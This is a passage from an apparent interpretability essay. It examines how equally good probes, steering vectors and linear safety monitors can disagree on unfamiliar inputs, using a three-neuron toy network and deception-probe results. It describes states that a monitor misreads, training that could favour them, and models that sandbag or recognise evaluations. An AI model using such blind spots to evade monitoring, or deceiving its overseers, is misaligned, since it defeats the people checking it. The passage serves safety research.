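| Output weights | (x, −0.4x, 0.8x) | 0 | yes |

All four removals make the output 0 for every input, so a test of behaviour would count each as a success. Removal always has this effect in a linear network when a direction passes exactly, because removing the coordinate is the same as swapping in its value for an input of 0. But after three of the four removals, x is still in the state, so further training could teach the network to use it again.

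Similarly, according to Mowshowitz, steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but had little effect on its unverbalized evaluation awareness. Anthropic wrote of "inhibiting" the representations, which is more accurate than saying they were removed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also found that several components of refusal remained after ablation.

It is just as hard to show that a model never represented a concept. Boxo and colleagues found that probes for deception did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70% to 80% accuracy on ordinary models with more than 7 billion. The small models may still represent deception in a way that linear probes trained on those arguments could not find.

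A more powerful search doesn't solve the problem, because the flexible alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied can construct a concept that isn't in the network. A researcher can defend at most a bounded claim, such as that no rotation with k up to 16 passed at any of the layers she tried. That claim would be much more convincing if she planted the concept in a copy of the model and showed that the same search finds it.

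### Two monitors that agree until something changes

A monitor reads a hidden state without altering it. Suppose large outputs from the three-neuron network are dangerous and an alarm should go off when the output exceeds 4. One monitor reads the third neuron, along (0, 0, 1). Another reads along the diagonal, (1, 1, 0)/√2, and multiplies the result by √2, which gives the sum of the first two neurons.

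| Situation | State | Output | Third-neuron monitor | Diagonal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, first neuron raised by 4 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 1, second neuron raised by 4 | (1, 4, 1) | 9 | 1 | 5 |

Both monitors are always right on ordinary inputs, so testing on those inputs can't distinguish them. Increasing the first neuron's activation triggers a false alarm from the diagonal monitor, since that neuron has no effect on the output. Increasing the second neuron's activation pushes the output to 9, but the third-neuron monitor doesn't detect this. A new kind of input, further training or a steering vector applied for another purpose could cause either increase.

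If the monitors have weights u and v, their readings of a state h differ by (u − v)ᵀh. In this example, u − v is (−1, −1, 1), which is perpendicular to every ordinary state, so the monitors agree on those states. When a new situation adds a vector e to an ordinary state, the readings differ by (u − v)ᵀe. Linear monitors that fit the ordinary states exactly can therefore disagree only about the part of a new state that lies outside the span of the ordinary ones.

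A direction can also be a perfect monitor without passing the swap test. Every direction except those with v1 + v3 = 0 gives a perfect reading of x after rescaling, including the first neuron, which fails the swap test completely. The perfect monitors have two free parameters, while the directions that pass the swap test have one. Training a monitor by DAS instead of as a probe would rule out many of these alternatives, but not the two in the table.

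Deception probes behave similarly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five probes trained on pairs in which the assistant's answers are identical and only the system prompt makes them honest or deceptive. On data similar to the training pairs, three probes had an AUROC of 1.000 and the others had 0.996 and 0.948. On two new datasets combined, the highest AUROC was 0.722. The probe with 0.996 fell to 0.571, while the one with 0.948 fell only to 0.696, so results on familiar data would have been a poor guide to which probe to deploy.

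Most of the loss came from the role-playing scenarios, where the content of an answer determines whether it is deceptive. None of the five probes exceeded 0.706 on them. Four stayed above 0.95 on AI Liar, where the context again determines whether an answer is deceptive. The paper mentions that a probe by the safety organisation Apollo Research reached 0.964 on the role-playing scenarios in a much larger model, and suggests scale as a plausible reason for the difference.

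Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show that the missing information can already be present. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset but lower on the two below. They then used the same training data but restricted the probe to a few of the 100 directions in which the training states vary most.

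| New dataset | All directions | Directions chosen with labelled target data | Directions chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

The middle column is an upper bound because the directions were chosen using labels from the new dataset. For the last column, a language model was given only training examples and judged which directions expressed a general contrast instead of a surface feature. Choosing the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily gave no improvement.

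The restricted probes may do worse than the original on role-playing scenarios, so the probes are not necessarily equally good solutions. Still, probes fitted to the same hidden states and labels can perform very differently elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars do not claim that their directions are unique or causal, and they say they have not tested the directions by intervention.

### Are prediction and control enough?

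One reply is that non-uniqueness matters little if the tools work. The DeepMind team no longer has complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen because success on them would indicate progress towards safety. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on the Sonnet 4.5 case, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Méloux and colleagues also allow that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. They think the dispute between Makelov and Wu disappears once each side says why it wants an explanation, since DAS can meet these practical goals even if it misdescribes the mechanism.

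This standard is demanding because simpler methods can perform better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that outputs a marker when it recognises an evaluation. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker and worked better than steering vectors. The DeepMind team applied the same standard to its own research. It had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but found that they mostly did not.

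Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite the same autoencoder result, which they see as a failure of identification because the training data did not determine which features should generalise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) also defines understanding in practical terms, but includes predicting behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", where non-uniqueness is most damaging.

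The pragmatists are right about interventions whose results someone measures. If a company steers a model to reduce rude replies and counts those replies every day, it matters little how many other vectors would have worked. Joshi and colleagues take a similar view, suggesting that steering may need only the right subspace and not particular axes within it, whereas editing single facts needs the individual axes.

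Safety monitoring is different because it matters most in situations nobody has tested. A laboratory can't collect an example of a model concealing a dangerous plan in deployment until the monitor has already caught or missed it. Training can make this worse if it rewards a model whenever the monitor raises no alarm, because it then favours states that the monitor misreads, such as (1, 4, 1) for the third-neuron monitor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

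Uniqueness would not remove that risk, because a unique solution can also fail when the network starts using its hidden state in a new way. According to Joshi and colleagues, uniqueness helps because researchers know which assumption to check and what kind of failure to expect if that assumption breaks.

### Measuring agreement

A practical compromise is to keep many equally good solutions and measure how often they disagree. Statisticians already do this for ordinary prediction. They call the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's a Rashomon set, a term that *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines formally. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures the set's ambiguity, which is the share of held-out cases on which its models give different predictions. For monitors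 and learned subspaces, the procedure would be:

1. Train many of them, varying the random start, the training examples, the dimension k and the training objective.
2. Keep all those that score within a stated tolerance of the best on held-out data.
3. Run every one of them on cases from the new situation.
4. Report the share of cases on which they differ, along with the tolerance and the number kept.

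For an intervention, the comparison would be between the model's answers after each version of the swap or steering vector.

This needs no labels for the new cases, so a laboratory could run it on real traffic. It also gives a minimum error rate, because when two yes-or-no monitors disagree, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 10% of new cases, their error rates add up to at least 10%, so the worse monitor is wrong at least 5% of the time.

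Checking for non-uniqueness may take only a modest amount of computation. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that, when predicting outcomes such as employment, small sets of models gave good estimates of ambiguity, in one comparison close to the value for about 2 million models. The sets had to be diverse, and this diversity came from varying both the data and the model parameters rather than from using more models. Subspaces in language models may behave differently, but diversity is probably at least as important there. As in the three-neuron network, repeated searches with the same data and objective may agree only because that objective has a single optimum.

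Agreement between monitors doesn't prove that they are right either. Suppose the input is 1, the first neuron falls by 4 and the second rises by 4. The state is (−3, 4, 1) and the output is 9, but the third-neuron and diagonal monitors both read 1. A monitor along the output weights would read 9 and so disagree with both. A low rate of disagreement is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the solutions being compared are varied.

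The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 contain a disagreement of this sort. According to a summary of the paper by Hua and colleagues, one of Anthropic's vectors stopped the model from mentioning evaluations but left the rate of misaligned behaviour unchanged, while another raised that rate to 8%. A laboratory that had tried only the first vector might have concluded that the model's good behaviour didn't depend on recognising the test. The vectors for Opus 4.6 are harder to compare. Most barely reduced the model's remarks about tests, so they aren't equally good solutions, and their small effect on misaligned behaviour is weak evidence against the one that worked.
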